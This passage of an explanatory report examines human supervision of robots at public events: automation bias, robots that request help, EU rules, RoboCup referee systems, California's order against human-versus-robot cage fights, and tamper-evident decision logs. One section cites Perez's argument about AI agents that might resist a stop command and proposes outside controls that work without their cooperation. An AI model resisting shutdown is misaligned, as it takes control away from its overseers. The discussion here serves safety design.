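Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having somebody approve each one without thinking. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police officers, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. "Meaningful" involvement usually implies that people understand the program and don't rely on it too much. But explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists even after training.

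He concludes that policies relying on people to check programs have two flaws. People can't do the checking reliably, and the promise of it makes faulty programs look acceptable. That promise also shifts blame to lower-ranking staff. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

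Green would instead put the burden on the institution. An agency would have to justify a program in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could use the program only after public review and approval. An organiser of a robot show could meet a similar demand by staging falls and stray movements in an empty hall and timing how quickly the supervisor stops the robots.

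### When does supervision work?

Defenders of human supervision can reply that it works when the person has enough time, information and authority. Green's evidence doesn't rule this out. He accepts that better design could improve supervision somewhat, for instance by making people decide for themselves before they see the program's advice. He also cites an American child welfare agency whose staff corrected many of a program's errors.

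His evidence also concerns a harder task than much of the work at a robot event. The official in his cases has to judge a program's prediction about somebody's future behaviour, and may be worse at predicting it than the program. A supervisor who sees a toddler walk onto a stage can recognise the danger without knowing how to make a humanoid robot balance.

DARPA's underground robot contest allowed each team one human supervisor. One team designed its robots to need very little human help but found the supervisor more useful than it had expected, according to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021). At the first contest in a tunnel, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong objects in the wrong places. As the fleet grew, the supervisor's workload rose substantially, and the team had to improve the controls to reduce it.

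The three conditions of time, information and authority help to decide which jobs a supervisor should have. Approving a fallen robot's attempt to stand up can meet all three if a camera shows whether anyone is near. A supervisor doesn't have enough time to interrupt a kick, and one who works through a link that lags by half a minute doesn't have current information. An employee who expects to lose their job for halting a sponsor's show lacks authority, even if the rules allow them to halt it.

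*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 standards, reports and papers. They include status reports from the robot, human permission to restart after a failure, and detection of operator fatigue. An organiser could use the taxonomy as a checklist of what engineers think a supervisor needs, but it doesn't show whether a supervisor who has all of it will react in time.

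### Robots that ask for help

A person can supervise more robots if each one signals when it needs help. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque and colleagues (2021) trained robots to imitate a person's demonstrations. A robot requests help when its surroundings differ too much from the demonstrations or when it estimates that it is unlikely to complete the task. The designers choose roughly how often it may request help, and the program sets the thresholds for these requests to match.

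In a test of the method, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game, which stood in for the supervisor's other work. The robots performed 80% better than with the next best method, and the people performed 58% better in the game. The test was too small to establish how the method would work in a large fleet.

*Fleet-DAgger* (2022) extended the approach to several supervisors and many robots, with a program that decides which robot gets help first. In simulations with 100 robots, the best version achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the comparison methods. A physical test used four robot arms and two remote supervisors. These results concern productivity, so a robot blocking a fire exit would get help first only if the designers had given that problem a high priority.

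Unnecessary requests use up the supervisor's time. If half the requests from the robot waiters were false alarms, each waiter would interrupt every 30 seconds instead of every 60, and the fan-out would drop from seven to four. The monitor that raised false alarms in 30% of a humanoid's safe states would also waste a supervisor's time if every alarm went to a person. Designers will want to raise the alarm threshold, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn that cutting interventions to save money can make robots less safe if they no longer get the help they need.

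A robot also can't request help with a danger it hasn't detected. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian never detected that she was underneath it. Supervisors should therefore keep watching the robots themselves, even when the robots can request help.

### Which stops should not depend on a person?

Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI systems. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, no person or mechanism had stopped the system. Someone could usually have stepped in on deepfakes and fraud but lacked clear legal authority, while for cars and robots the technical means of stopping was mostly missing. The 80% figure probably overstates how often stops fail in general, because a database of harm rarely includes cases where a stop prevented all harm.

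Perez draws a legal argument from this, mainly about AI agents that might resist a stop command. Perez argues that if nobody can guarantee a stop from inside such a system, the law should require advance limits on what it can do and outside controls that work without its cooperation. Railways are Perez's example. No rule can shorten a train's braking distance, but speed limits and gaps between trains can make sure it has enough room to stop.

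This argument applies even if a robot doesn't resist being stopped, because a stop button fails when a person reacts too slowly. Protective stops and stops after a lost heartbeat signal should therefore never wait for a person's decision. A robot should also stop by itself when a joint meets unexpected resistance or, if it needs supervision, when its supervisor leaves the controls.

Sensors make mistakes, and the San Francisco power cut showed what can happen when machines stop in the wrong place, so operators should plan where robots stop. These risks are a weak reason to make a robot wait for a person before stopping. The supervisor should be able to order a stop when the sensors miss a hazard, but not cancel one while somebody is still within the robot's reach.

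### What does EU law require?

Two European Union laws deal with human supervision directly:

| | Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Mobile machines with an autonomous mode | High-risk AI systems, including some safety components of products |
| Applies from | 20 January 2027 | 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
| Information | A complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, with alerts to danger | Enough to understand the system's limits and notice when it goes wrong |
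| Powers | Stop it, start it, or bring it to a safe position and safe state | Ignore or reverse its output, intervene, or stop it |

The Machinery Regulation requires a supervisory function "where relevant". The supervisor may use this function only when they can see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen, and when the machine's protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not operate. The machine must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor is giving orders, which is consistent with the case for stops that don't depend on a person.

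These duties would apply to a delivery robot or a humanoid that chooses its own path. A humanoid that an operator steers throughout a show has no autonomous mode in this sense, so the general rules on controls and emergency stops apply instead. The regulation also excludes equipment made specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks, but that exclusion probably doesn't cover a general-purpose humanoid that a park rents.

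The AI Act covers fewer robots than its wording might suggest. AI in a product is high-risk if the product needs an independent safety assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. A learned program that detects people and triggers a stop could qualify, while one that only chooses dance steps might not. The August 2028 date comes from a revision that entered into force in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Lawmakers also sought to reduce the AI Act's overlap with the Machinery Regulation, so makers of humanoids may have to meet the AI requirements through that regulation rather than directly under Article 14.

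Where Article 14 does apply, the system's design must help its overseers remain aware of automation bias. Green's evidence suggests that awareness alone won't protect them from it. Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order the suspension or what evidence is enough.

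Neither law sets a maximum number of robots per supervisor, unlike the aviation rules that limit how many drones one pilot may fly. But the Machinery Regulation requires the supervisor to have a complete and accurate view, which could limit the number in practice, since a maker would struggle to show that one person has such a view of 100 humanoids in a crowd. The requirement covers only machines that reach the EU market after the regulation takes effect, so robots sold there earlier can keep performing under the older rules.

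## What does an independent referee control, and who fills that role outside competitions?

A supervisor usually works for the team or company that owns the robots, so pressing the stop button may lose the supervisor's own side a goal or a fee. An independent referee has no such reason to hesitate, but needs some way of reaching the robots. The people, software and radio link that let a referee stop the robots form a referee system. RoboCup, an annual international robot competition, has developed one for a league of small wheeled robots that play football, and its rules set out in detail who may stop what.

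### How a decision travels from the referee to a robot

In the RoboCup Small Size League, robots at most 18 centimetres wide and 15 centimetres high play autonomously with an orange golf ball. Teams have up to eleven robots in the upper division and up to six in the lower. The rules forbid people to enter anything into a team's system during play, except in breaks and timeouts, so an engineer who sees a robot misbehaving can't take over and steer it away.

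Every official match needs four impartial people:

- The referee has full authority over the match and is responsible for the safety of people and robots.
- The assistant referee watches for incidents that the referee can't see.
- The game controller operator enters the referee's decisions into a program called the game controller.
- The vision expert looks after the shared cameras that track the robots and the ball.

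If a robot starts ramming the goal, the referee calls a halt. The operator enters the command into the game controller, which broadcasts it over the network, and each team's computer relays it to the robots by radio. Before the match, the referee checks that both teams are receiving the commands.

The last part of this route runs through equipment the teams built themselves. If a team's software has crashed, the halt command may never get from its computer to its robots. Someone can pick up a robot the size of a saucepan, but it would be unsafe to do that with a kicking humanoid.

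A match has only ten minutes of playing time but uses four officials. The league takes them from teams that are not playing, and every team must be able to supply people who know the roles.

### Why "stop" does not mean standing still

The league has two commands for interrupting play, "stop" and "halt", whose names are misleading to outsiders. On "stop", robots may keep moving, but they must slow to less than 1.5 metres a second, stay at least half a metre from the ball and leave it alone. On "halt", no robot may move. After either command, robots have two seconds to slow down or brake.

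The referee calls "stop" after a goal or foul, or when the ball leaves the field. The referee can then put the ball back by hand while the robots take up their positions. "Halt" is for emergencies, such as a robot out of control, and for whenever anyone other than the referees enters the field. The referee may also call a halt at will.

A halt is still weaker than an emergency stop on a factory robot. A robot moving at 3 metres a second that braked evenly over the full two seconds would travel another 3 metres, a quarter of the length of the larger field. A halt also ends without anybody resetting the robots by hand. The next command is always "stop", after which all the robots may move again.

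The speed limit during a stop is meant to protect people on the field. The RoboCup Small Size League introduced it in 2014 at 1 metre per second and raised it to 1.5 the following year, according to the rule history in the league's *Rules*. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, the change allowed 2.25 times as much energy in a collision. A three-kilogram robot at the higher limit still carries only about 3.4 joules. A 35-kilogram humanoid at the same speed would carry about 39 joules, far above the contact limit for an adult's chest. A league for large humanoids would do better to call a halt whenever a person walks onto the field.

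The limit doesn't apply while robots are putting the ball in place by themselves. If a robot breaks the limit, its team gets a foul, but the referee system doesn't slow the robot down.

### What the automatic referee can judge

People can't measure a golf ball's speed by eye or tell which of two fast robots caused a crash. The league first allowed automatic referees in 2007 and made them compulsory in 2018. Between those dates, Danny Zhu, Joydeep Biswas and Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early automatic referee called AutoRef. It took the positions of the ball and the robots from the league's shared cameras and checked them against the rules.

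A program can apply a rule only if the rule is measurable. In 2018 the league therefore also added a measurable definition of a crash. When two robots from different teams collide, the program calculates how fast they were closing in on each other:

closing speed = |(v₁ − v₂) · u|

Here v₁ and v₂ are the velocities of the two robots, and u is an arrow of length 1 that points from one robot to the other. If the closing speed is above 1.5 metres a second, the faster robot has committed a foul, or both have if their speeds differ by less than 0.3 metres a second.

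Suppose one robot drives at 2 metres a second straight at another that is coming towards it at 1 metre a second. The closing speed is 3 metres a second, and the faster robot is at fault. If the slower one had been driving away, the closing speed would have been 1 metre a second and neither would have committed a foul. A glancing blow also has a lower closing speed. A robot that hits a stationary opponent while moving at 2 metres a second, at 60 degrees to the line between them, has a closing speed of 2 × cos 60° = 1 metre a second.

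The formula ignores weight, which is reasonable for robots that all have to fit into the same small cylinder. But a heavy humanoid can do much more damage than a light one at the same speed.

The automatic referee also reports shots faster than 6.5 metres a second, dribbles longer than a metre and balls that leave the field. The human referee decides whether a robot has pushed another, deliberately held the ball or tipped over, and whether a team has behaved badly. If the software detects a possible goal, the game halts and the human referee decides whether to award it.

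The league still leaves falls, the most serious hazard with humanoids, to people. The shared cameras track coloured patterns on top of the robots, which are out of view when a robot lies on its side. An automatic referee for humanoids would need other sensors, or a signal from each robot when it falls.

A match may use several automatic referees and decide by majority vote. If three automatic referees each made a wrong call in 5% of cases, and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in only about 0.7%. But they normally rely on the same cameras, so if a camera loses track of the ball, all three can make the same mistake. The remedy for this common-cause failure is the human referee, who has a separate view of the field and may overrule the software.

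The league now uses newer programs than AutoRef, including one from TIGERs Mannheim, a team that competes in the league. The league requires new automatic referees to be open source, so rival teams can inspect the code for bias. New referees must also be announced at least three months before a competition, and the technical committee decides whether to use them.

The software has to be updated whenever the rules change. For 2026 the league added an area behind the goals of the upper division where substitute robots may wait and move about during play. Steerneman, writing for the technical committee, told teams that the game controller, the TIGERs referee and the data format that describes the field had all been updated. If only one of the two programs had been updated, the referee might have penalised robots for being in the new area.

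### Penalties, challenges and the forced timeout

The game controller counts each team's fouls, and every third foul brings a yellow card, which means the team must play with one robot fewer for two minutes of playing time. If a team with two active yellow cards gets another, the new card becomes a red card and lasts until the end of the game. The referee can also show a card immediately for a severe foul, such as serious violent contact.

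A referee can't impose harsher penalties alone. A team that can't field a single robot that satisfies the rules may have to forfeit the match, which counts as a 0–10 defeat. A team can be disqualified from the whole tournament if its members ignore safety guidelines. Members of the technical and organising committees must agree to either penalty.

Penalties encourage teams to build better-behaved robots, but they are too slow to prevent an imminent collision. After a yellow card during play, for example, a team has ten seconds to remove a robot. When there is immediate danger, the rules require the referee to make the team remove any robot that looks like a safety threat.

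Teams can appeal with challenge flags, an idea borrowed from American football. Each team starts with three flags and can use one only if it has a timeout left. Every challenge uses up a flag, and the team also loses a timeout if the referee was right. If the referee was wrong, the decision is corrected. These limits make teams think before they challenge a decision. The system suits disputes about goals and fouls, but in a dispute about safety, the robot should stop before the team argues its case.

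Under the rules, the referee is also not liable for injuries or damage. A court might disagree, but the rule is useful because a volunteer who fears being held liable for a broken robot may wait too long before calling a halt.

The league's "forced timeout" rule lets a team ask for a break when, for instance, its software has crashed or its robots are damaging themselves. Play continues until the next stoppage or for at most ten seconds, although the referee may stop it earlier if no promising play is under way. The team receives a yellow card and has to take a timeout immediately. The rule was called "emergency stop", although it is not one in the engineering sense, until the league renamed it for 2026 to make the wording clearer.

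The new name is better. In ten seconds a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second could travel 15 metres, more than the length of the field. The yellow card makes sense as a fairness rule, since a losing team would otherwise call for a break whenever its opponents attacked, but it also gives teams a reason not to report a robot that is starting to fail. Nobody should be penalised for reporting a danger to people, so the referee should call an immediate halt when a robot is dangerous.

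### Asking for a stop and making one

At many events, a referee can only shout to an engineer. Suppose the shout takes one second, the engineer takes another second to find and press the button, and the radio stop takes effect 0.35 seconds later, as in the earlier heartbeat example. A humanoid running at 2 metres a second covers 4.7 metres before it starts to brake. If the referee has the button, that distance falls to 0.7 metres.

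The engineer also has to agree with the referee, which may take more than a second if the engineer's robot is about to score. A loud crowd or a language barrier adds more delay.

Since 2025, the rules of RoboCupJunior, a contest for students, have required football robots at the World Championships to carry a communications module "for referees to control the robots". This lets referees start and stop every team's robots directly through the same system.

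How much safety such a module adds depends on how it connects to the rest of the robot:

| How the referee stops the robot | What the stop passes through | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Shouts to the team | Engineer, handset, radio, robot's program | Noise, or an engineer who hesitates |
| Broadcasts to the teams' computers | Network, team's computer, team's radio | A crashed computer or a lost radio link |
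| Signals a module that informs the robot's program | Referee's radio, module, robot's program | A crashed program |
| Signals a module wired to a safety controller | Referee's radio, module, safety controller | A fault in the module or the controller |

In the last arrangement, a heartbeat can make the robot stop if the radio signal is lost, so the loss doesn't block the stop. The safety controller can then cut motor power on a small wheeled robot, but on a humanoid it would have to start the fallback controller.

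Humanoid football has long linked the referee's software directly to the robots. In 2009, all teams in the RoboCup Standard Platform League used the same small humanoid, the Nao. The rules that year allowed robots on the field to communicate only with each other and with the GameController, the program that passed on the referee's decisions. A penalised field player spent 30 seconds off the field.

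RoboCup founded the Humanoid Soccer League for 2026, with three robots a side in most matches and five in some. B-Human, a team in the league, has built a wireless emergency button into its router that can stop its robots at any time during development and practice matches. This is a sensible precaution, but the team controls the button, and it stops only that team's robots. A referee's button would have to stop both teams at once, because a stopped robot is an obstacle for opponents that are still moving.

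If every robot carries the same module for the referee's stop button, one design fault can prevent the referee from stopping any of them. A hurried referee can also stop the wrong robot and deprive a team of a goal, so the rules need a fair way to restart play. Because of these risks, teams should keep their own stop buttons too, and neither the referee nor a team should be able to cancel the other's stop.

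A referee also needs commands other than "go" and "stop". In the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League, officials in race control send driverless cars electronic versions of the flags used to signal human drivers. During the league's first race, in April 2024, a car spun and race control showed a yellow flag, which forbids overtaking. The cars behind it stopped because their programs did not allow them to pass it. Human drivers know they may drive slowly past a stationary wreck under a yellow flag, but programs need an explicit command, which officials have to plan before the race.

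### Referees at humanoid games and fights

The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing had 666 teams and about 2,000 robots, and more events required full autonomy than before. Some robots ran into padded barriers, which soften a crash but can't switch off a robot that gets up and keeps running in the wrong direction.

Full autonomy makes the referee's job harder because no engineer is already holding a handset to steer the robot. A large number of teams adds to the difficulty. If 666 teams each bring their own radio and stop button, a referee depends on whichever engineer is nearby. A common module like RoboCupJunior's would remove that dependence, but it would have to work with robots of very different sizes and designs.

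Fighting leagues add a conflict of interest when the organiser also makes the robots. The Chinese company EngineAI organises the Ultimate Robot Knock-out Legend, a tournament in Shenzhen that invited 32 teams to fight with EngineAI's T800 humanoid. On the opening night in July 2026, a high kick knocked one robot's head out of its socket. The fight continued with the head hanging loose until the damaged robot fell and crushed its head, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Fears of Killer Robots, Humanoid MMA Fight in China* (2026).

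The report does not mention who could have ended the fight. In the Small Size League, a robot has to leave the field if it breaks or drops parts that threaten other robots. EngineAI has a commercial reason to avoid such a rule, because footage of the kick spread quickly and advertised its product. It also has a reason to want one, because a T800 injuring somebody would be very bad publicity. A referee who could end a bout without consulting the company would not have to weigh these interests.

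Smaller leagues have also started. In August 2025 hundreds of people packed around a cage in a San Francisco basement to watch a G1 box against a T1, a humanoid from Booster Robotics. People piloted both robots. A photograph in The San Francisco Standard's *The most San Francisco sport ever?* (2025) shows a referee watching a bout closely. A referee who has no separate way to stop the robots can help only if the pilots listen.

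### Four conditions for independence

The examples suggest four conditions that a referee has to meet:

- No stake in the result. The referee, and whoever pays or appoints the referee, should neither gain nor lose if a robot stops.
- A separate channel. The stop signal should not depend on the program, computer or radio that may have caused the trouble.
- Separate sensors. The referee should be able to see what is happening without relying on the robot's own account of it.
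- Authority to stop. Everyone involved must have accepted beforehand that the referee's stop is binding, even if it later turns out to have been unnecessary.

A referee who lacks one of these conditions can still be useful, but the system is likely to fail at that point. The Small Size League's referee has clear authority and a direct view of the field, but depends on the teams' computers to deliver a halt. The referee's neutrality is also imperfect, because non-playing teams provide the officials, and one of those teams may meet the winner in the next round. The league usually splits the four roles between two teams, which makes it harder for either team to favour a side. An event with large prizes should use officials from outside the competition.

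Away from competitions, it is hard to find anybody who meets all four:

| | No stake | Separate channel | Separate sensors | Authority to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who operates a show robot | No | No | Yes, by watching | Yes, but the employer may object |
| Safety officer employed by the venue | No | Only if the venue provides one | Yes, by watching | Depends on the venue |
| Fire crew facing a stalled driverless taxi | Yes | No, only a telephone line to the company | Yes, by watching | Over the scene, but not over the car's program |
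| State athletic commission | Yes | No | Only if it sends officials | Over fights that the law covers |

The operator at the museum in Xiangyang, where a robot kicked out a girl's teeth, worked for the company that supplied the show. The amusement park manager Huang Nan does better by posting a safety officer at each performance, but the park pays that officer and also earns money from the show. During the San Francisco power cut, firefighters had no stake in Waymo's service and could see which cars were in the way, but they had no command to move them. Accident investigators may have no stake either, but they arrive too late to stop anything.

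A referee becomes less independent when the person who profits from the show also decides whether to rehire them. Payment by itself does not remove a referee's independence, since professional referees in human sports are paid too.

### California's order against human-versus-robot fights

A dispute in California shows what can happen when a regulator is neutral and has authority, but its authority comes from a law written for people. On 18 September 2026, REK (Robot Entertainment Kombat), a company that stages fights between humanoid robots, put the internet personality Frankie LaPenna in a cage in San Francisco against three of them, one after another. A human pilot controlled the robots remotely. LaPenna wore a helmet and padding and beat two of the three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Human vs. Robot' cage match was a hit* (2026). He hurt his hand punching metal.

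REK's video listed one of the robots at six feet and 200 pounds (1.83 metres and 91 kilograms), with a kick force of 850 pounds. That is about 3,800 newtons, more than 13 times the limit for a brief impact on an adult's chest. The figure comes from the promoter, who has reason to exaggerate it, and padding would have spread the force. Still, one kick knocked LaPenna across the mat. Infobae's *El video de boxeo entre el influencer Frankie LaPenna y un robot* (2026) reports that he had signed a waiver that covered even his death. In the last bout he grew tired and asked for the match to end, which an unconscious fighter can't do.

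Five days later the California State Athletic Commission, which regulates boxing and martial arts in the state, ordered REK to cease and desist. The order, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Robotics startup has real human vs. robot cage match* (2026), forbids any boxing or mixed martial arts contest, match or exhibition "involving any human" without the commission's prior approval. The commission also warned that holding or promoting one without a licence is a misdemeanour, a minor crime.

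#### The commission's case and the organiser's reply

The commission relies on section 18640 of the state's boxing law. The section, published in the California Business and Professions Code's *Jurisdiction, Licenses, And Exemptions* (2010), gives the commission sole jurisdiction over boxing and full-contact martial arts, and bars anyone from promoting or taking part in a "contest, match, or exhibition" without a licence. The commission interprets this as covering any fight with at least one human fighter, even if the opponent is a robot. The commission's stated aim is to protect the people involved, and a metal opponent clearly increases the risk to them.

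REK's chief executive, Cix Liv, told the Los Angeles Times that the company had not sought approval because a match needs two people, and that the state was welcome to argue in court that "actuators are somehow persons". His argument has a basis in the California Business and Professions Code, which defines "contest" and "match" as a fight "between two or more persons" with full contact that may cause physical harm to the opponent.

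The state could answer his argument in two ways. Section 18640 mentions exhibitions as well as contests and matches, so the commission could say that LaPenna's fight was at least an exhibition. Liv could reply that martial arts exhibitions also count as contests under the definition, and so also require two people. The state's better argument may be that two people did take part. REK's own description of the video said that LaPenna and the robot's operator, Nick, "were told to try their best". On this view, Nick fought LaPenna using a robot. A judge might still object that the law is meant for opponents who can both be hurt, and Nick was in no danger.

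No court has ruled on either position, according to International Business Times' *California Orders a Halt to Human-vs-Robot Cage Fights*. The argument about the pilot would no longer apply if the robot fought autonomously. That would weaken the state's case, even though there would be no pilot who could decide to hold back against the human fighter.

#### Fights that the order does not cover

Tom's Hardware notes that the order's wording also doesn't cover fights between robots, which REK has returned to for now. Infobae reports that REK planned a fight in San Francisco in October 2026 between humanoid robots armed with blades, and quotes Liv as promising the experience of a blood sport without anybody getting hurt.

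Liv's promise is plausible for the fighters, since a robot can't be hurt in the way a boxer can, but it is less reassuring for the audience. About 100 people watched LaPenna's fight, and a blade that snaps off a robot's arm can fly out of the cage. A law that protects human fighters covers most of the risk in human boxing. When robots fight each other, the people in danger are the spectators, the crew and anyone who enters the cage to retrieve a fallen machine. The commission's order doesn't protect them, though other laws, such as those on workplace safety or public gatherings, may.

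The commission has said it will consider new guidance as the technology develops, but REK may not wait for it. Liv said the company might hold its next human-versus-robot fight in Las Vegas or another state, where the same robots could fight under different rules.

#### What would approval have added?

California's rules for human boxing separate the referee from the promoter. The contents of the California State Athletic Commission's *Laws & Regulations* (2018) list rules under which the commission selects, licenses and grades referees, and a rule that gives the referee the power to stop a contest. The California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Business and Professions Code* lists sections on a doctor's authority to stop a match, when a match must be stopped, and promoters with an interest in a boxer.

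The state doesn't require this separation everywhere. Under its wrestling rules, the club that puts on the show selects the referee. A promoter might argue that robot fights are closer to wrestling because they are entertainment and the machines can be repaired. That may be right as long as nobody can be hit, but someone could have been hit in LaPenna's cage.

REK never applied, so the commission had no chance to appoint a referee or a doctor. An ordinary boxing referee would have solved only part of the problem. A referee stops a boxing match by stepping between the fighters, who recognise the gesture and usually obey it. Stepping in front of a 91-kilogram robot in mid-kick would only endanger the referee, and the robot's pilot, who worked through a virtual-reality system, might not notice a wave from the side. The commission could provide neutrality and legal authority, but it would also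 have to require the referee to hold a stop transmitter and test the device before the fight.

### Who could do the job at public events?

Lawmakers could close part of the gap by basing permission on the danger to people instead of the number of human fighters. A city or state might require a permit for any public event with robots above a certain weight or speed. The permit could name a safety referee whom the organiser can't dismiss, and require that referee's stop button to work on every robot. Before the event opened, the referee would test the button on each robot and exclude any that kept moving.

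Requiring a state official at every robot contest would add costs and paperwork that mainly hurt small clubs, and a school contest with robots of one or two kilograms doesn't need one. California's boxing law exempts contests held by or for schools, colleges and universities. For robots, a threshold based on weight and speed would be safer than an exemption based on the organiser, because an 80-kilogram humanoid falls just as hard whoever runs the event.

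A large event could share the work of refereeing among its participants. The Small Size League requires every team to supply trained officials, and teams at humanoid games could do the same for matches in which they aren't playing. This works because the teams already understand the robots and have to follow the same rules the next day. A touring company that rents dancing robots to shopping centres has no other teams to draw on, so the venue or the city would have to find the referee.

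No restaurant will hire a referee for a dancing robot, so the best substitute is to divide the job between the waiters and someone from outside. Every waiter should be able to stop the robot with a button on its body, without asking the manager or fearing a reprimand. The outsider, such as a city inspector or the restaurant's insurer, could visit without warning, ask a waiter to stop the robot mid-routine, and withdraw permission for the show if the waiter can't.

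## What must a robot's decision log record, and what can it prove?

A waiter or a referee can stop a robot without knowing what went wrong, but someone still has to find the cause before the robot performs again. A video may not be enough. When a robot kicked a boy in Xinjiang, it may have been following a stored routine or responding to a mistaken button press, and the kick would look the same on video either way. A decision log would help investigators tell which happened, because it shows the commands the robot received.

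### What does an investigator need to know?

| Field | What the robot should record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and time to the millisecond, from a clock that all the robots share | What happened first? |
| Software version | Version of each program and settings file | Were all the robots running the same software? |
| Sensor summary | Own position, speed and balance; people and objects nearby | Did the robot detect the child? |
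| Command and source | The command, and the handset, referee or program that sent it | Did a person order the kick? |
| Action | What the program chose, what it ordered the joints to do and what they did | Did the program or a motor fail? |
| Limits | Speed, torque and boundaries in force at that moment | Had somebody raised the speed limit? |
| Stops and interventions | Stop signals, missed heartbeats, resets and takeovers | Did anyone try to stop the robot, and when? |

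The source of each command matters most at public shows, where an operator and a stored program share control. A record of that source would have shown whether an employee started the wrong dance at the Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino.

The log needs to record the movements the program ordered separately from those the robot made. If the program ordered a knee to bend by 20 degrees and it bent by 60, investigators should look at the motor first. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) points out that joint positions also let investigators work out the robot's pose. This helps when no camera filmed a fall.

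### A sample log of a collision

Suppose two humanoids on the same football team, Red 2 and Red 4, are running after the ball at 2 metres a second, with Red 2 behind. The referee sends a "slow" command, which should lower every robot's speed limit to 0.5 metres a second. Less than a second later, Red 2 runs into Red 4's back. These are the important lines of their logs, with times in seconds after 14:03:

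| Time | Robot and software | Sensed | Command and source | Action | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.02 | Red 4, v2.1 | Own speed 2.0 m/s | "Slow" from referee | Brake | 0.5 m/s |
| 10.02 | Red 2, v2.0 | Own speed 2.0 m/s; Red 4 is 0.9 m ahead | "Slow" from referee | Run to ball | 2.0 m/s |
| 10.52 | Red 4, v2.1 | Own speed 0.5 m/s | None | Walk to ball | 0.5 m/s |
| 10.52 | Red 2, v2.0 | Own speed 2.0 m/s; Red 4 is 0.5 m ahead | None | Run to ball | 2.0 m/s |
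| 10.80 | Red 2, v2.0 | Own speed 2.0 m/s; Red 4 is 0.1 m ahead | Stop from engineer's handset | Brake | 0 m/s |
| 10.88 | Red 2, v2.0 | Own speed 1.8 m/s; impact in front | None | Brake | 0 m/s |
| 10.88 | Red 4, v2.1 | Own speed 0.5 m/s; impact from behind | None | Recover balance | 0.5 m/s |

The log suggests that Red 2 was at fault, although spectators watching a video might blame Red 4 because it would seem to brake for no reason. Both robots received the referee's command at the same moment, which rules out a radio failure. Red 2 detected its teammate throughout, so its camera was working. But its speed limit stayed at 2 metres a second after the command, and it was running older software, version 2.0, which probably ignores the "slow" command. The team can test this by sending the command to a robot on a stand with each version in turn.

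The engineer pressed the stop button 0.08 seconds before the impact, too late to prevent it. The log can't show why nobody had updated Red 2, so the investigators would have to ask the team. It also doesn't show why Red 2 kept running with another robot half a metre in front of it.

### How much data, and how accurate a clock?

If twenty robots each write a 200-byte record 50 times a second, they produce 200,000 bytes a second, or about 0.7 gigabytes an hour. A four-hour show would fit on a cheap memory card. At two bytes per angle, the ordered and actual angles of 25 joints take up only half of each record.

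Video takes far more room than the rest of the log. A camera that records 5 megabits a second fills about 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so twenty robots with one camera each would fill about 45 gigabytes an hour. They could record everything else continuously and keep video only from the 30 seconds before and after a stop or an impact.

Recording less often saves storage space but can miss the accident. A robot running at 2 metres a second moves 4 centimetres between records if it logs 50 times a second. If it logs once a second, it moves 2 metres between records, and a whole kick can happen between them.

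When investigators compare two robots' logs, differences between their clocks matter. If one robot runs at 2 metres a second towards a stationary one, an error of 0.1 seconds between their clocks misplaces the moving robot by 0.2 metres. The error can also reverse the order of events. If Red 2's clock were 0.1 seconds fast, the engineer's stop would appear at 10.90, after the impact that Red 4 recorded at 10.88.

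To avoid this, the referee's computer can broadcast the time, and each robot can log how far its own clock differs. Investigators can also line up two logs afterwards using an event recorded in both, such as the jolt of the collision.

### How can anyone tell whether somebody changed the log?

A team whose robot has injured someone has a reason to alter the log. A chain of hashes makes alterations visible. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, in this case 32 bytes long. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same one. Each new fingerprint covers the new record and the previous fingerprint:

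hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. If the team changes Red 2's recorded speed limit at 10.02 from 2.0 to 0.5, the fingerprint of that record and all later fingerprints no longer match.

The team could still recalculate every fingerprint that follows its change, or delete the last ten seconds of the log. Each robot should therefore send its latest fingerprint once a second to somebody outside the team, such as the referee. For twenty robots that is only 640 bytes a second. A team that rewrote its log would then have to explain why the log didn't match the referee's list.

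A fingerprint can show that a record is missing but can't restore it, so somebody other than the operator should also hold a copy of the log itself. That copy would survive even if a robot burned or sank. Twenty robots would need 1.6 megabits a second to send their logs during the show, which an ordinary wireless network can carry.

Even an unbroken chain doesn't prove that the records were true when the robot wrote them. A badly calibrated sensor can put wrong positions in the log without breaking the chain, which is one reason to collect videos and witness accounts too.

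An operator may also have switched part of the recording off. In August 2024 a motorboat on Lake Erie hit an uncrewed research vessel whose cameras and video recording were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. An event organiser can prevent this by refusing to start any robot whose recorder isn't running.

### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

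Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, and argued that robots are unlikely to win public trust without one. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) followed with a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They call the recorder "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to use a social robot, one designed to interact with people, without one.

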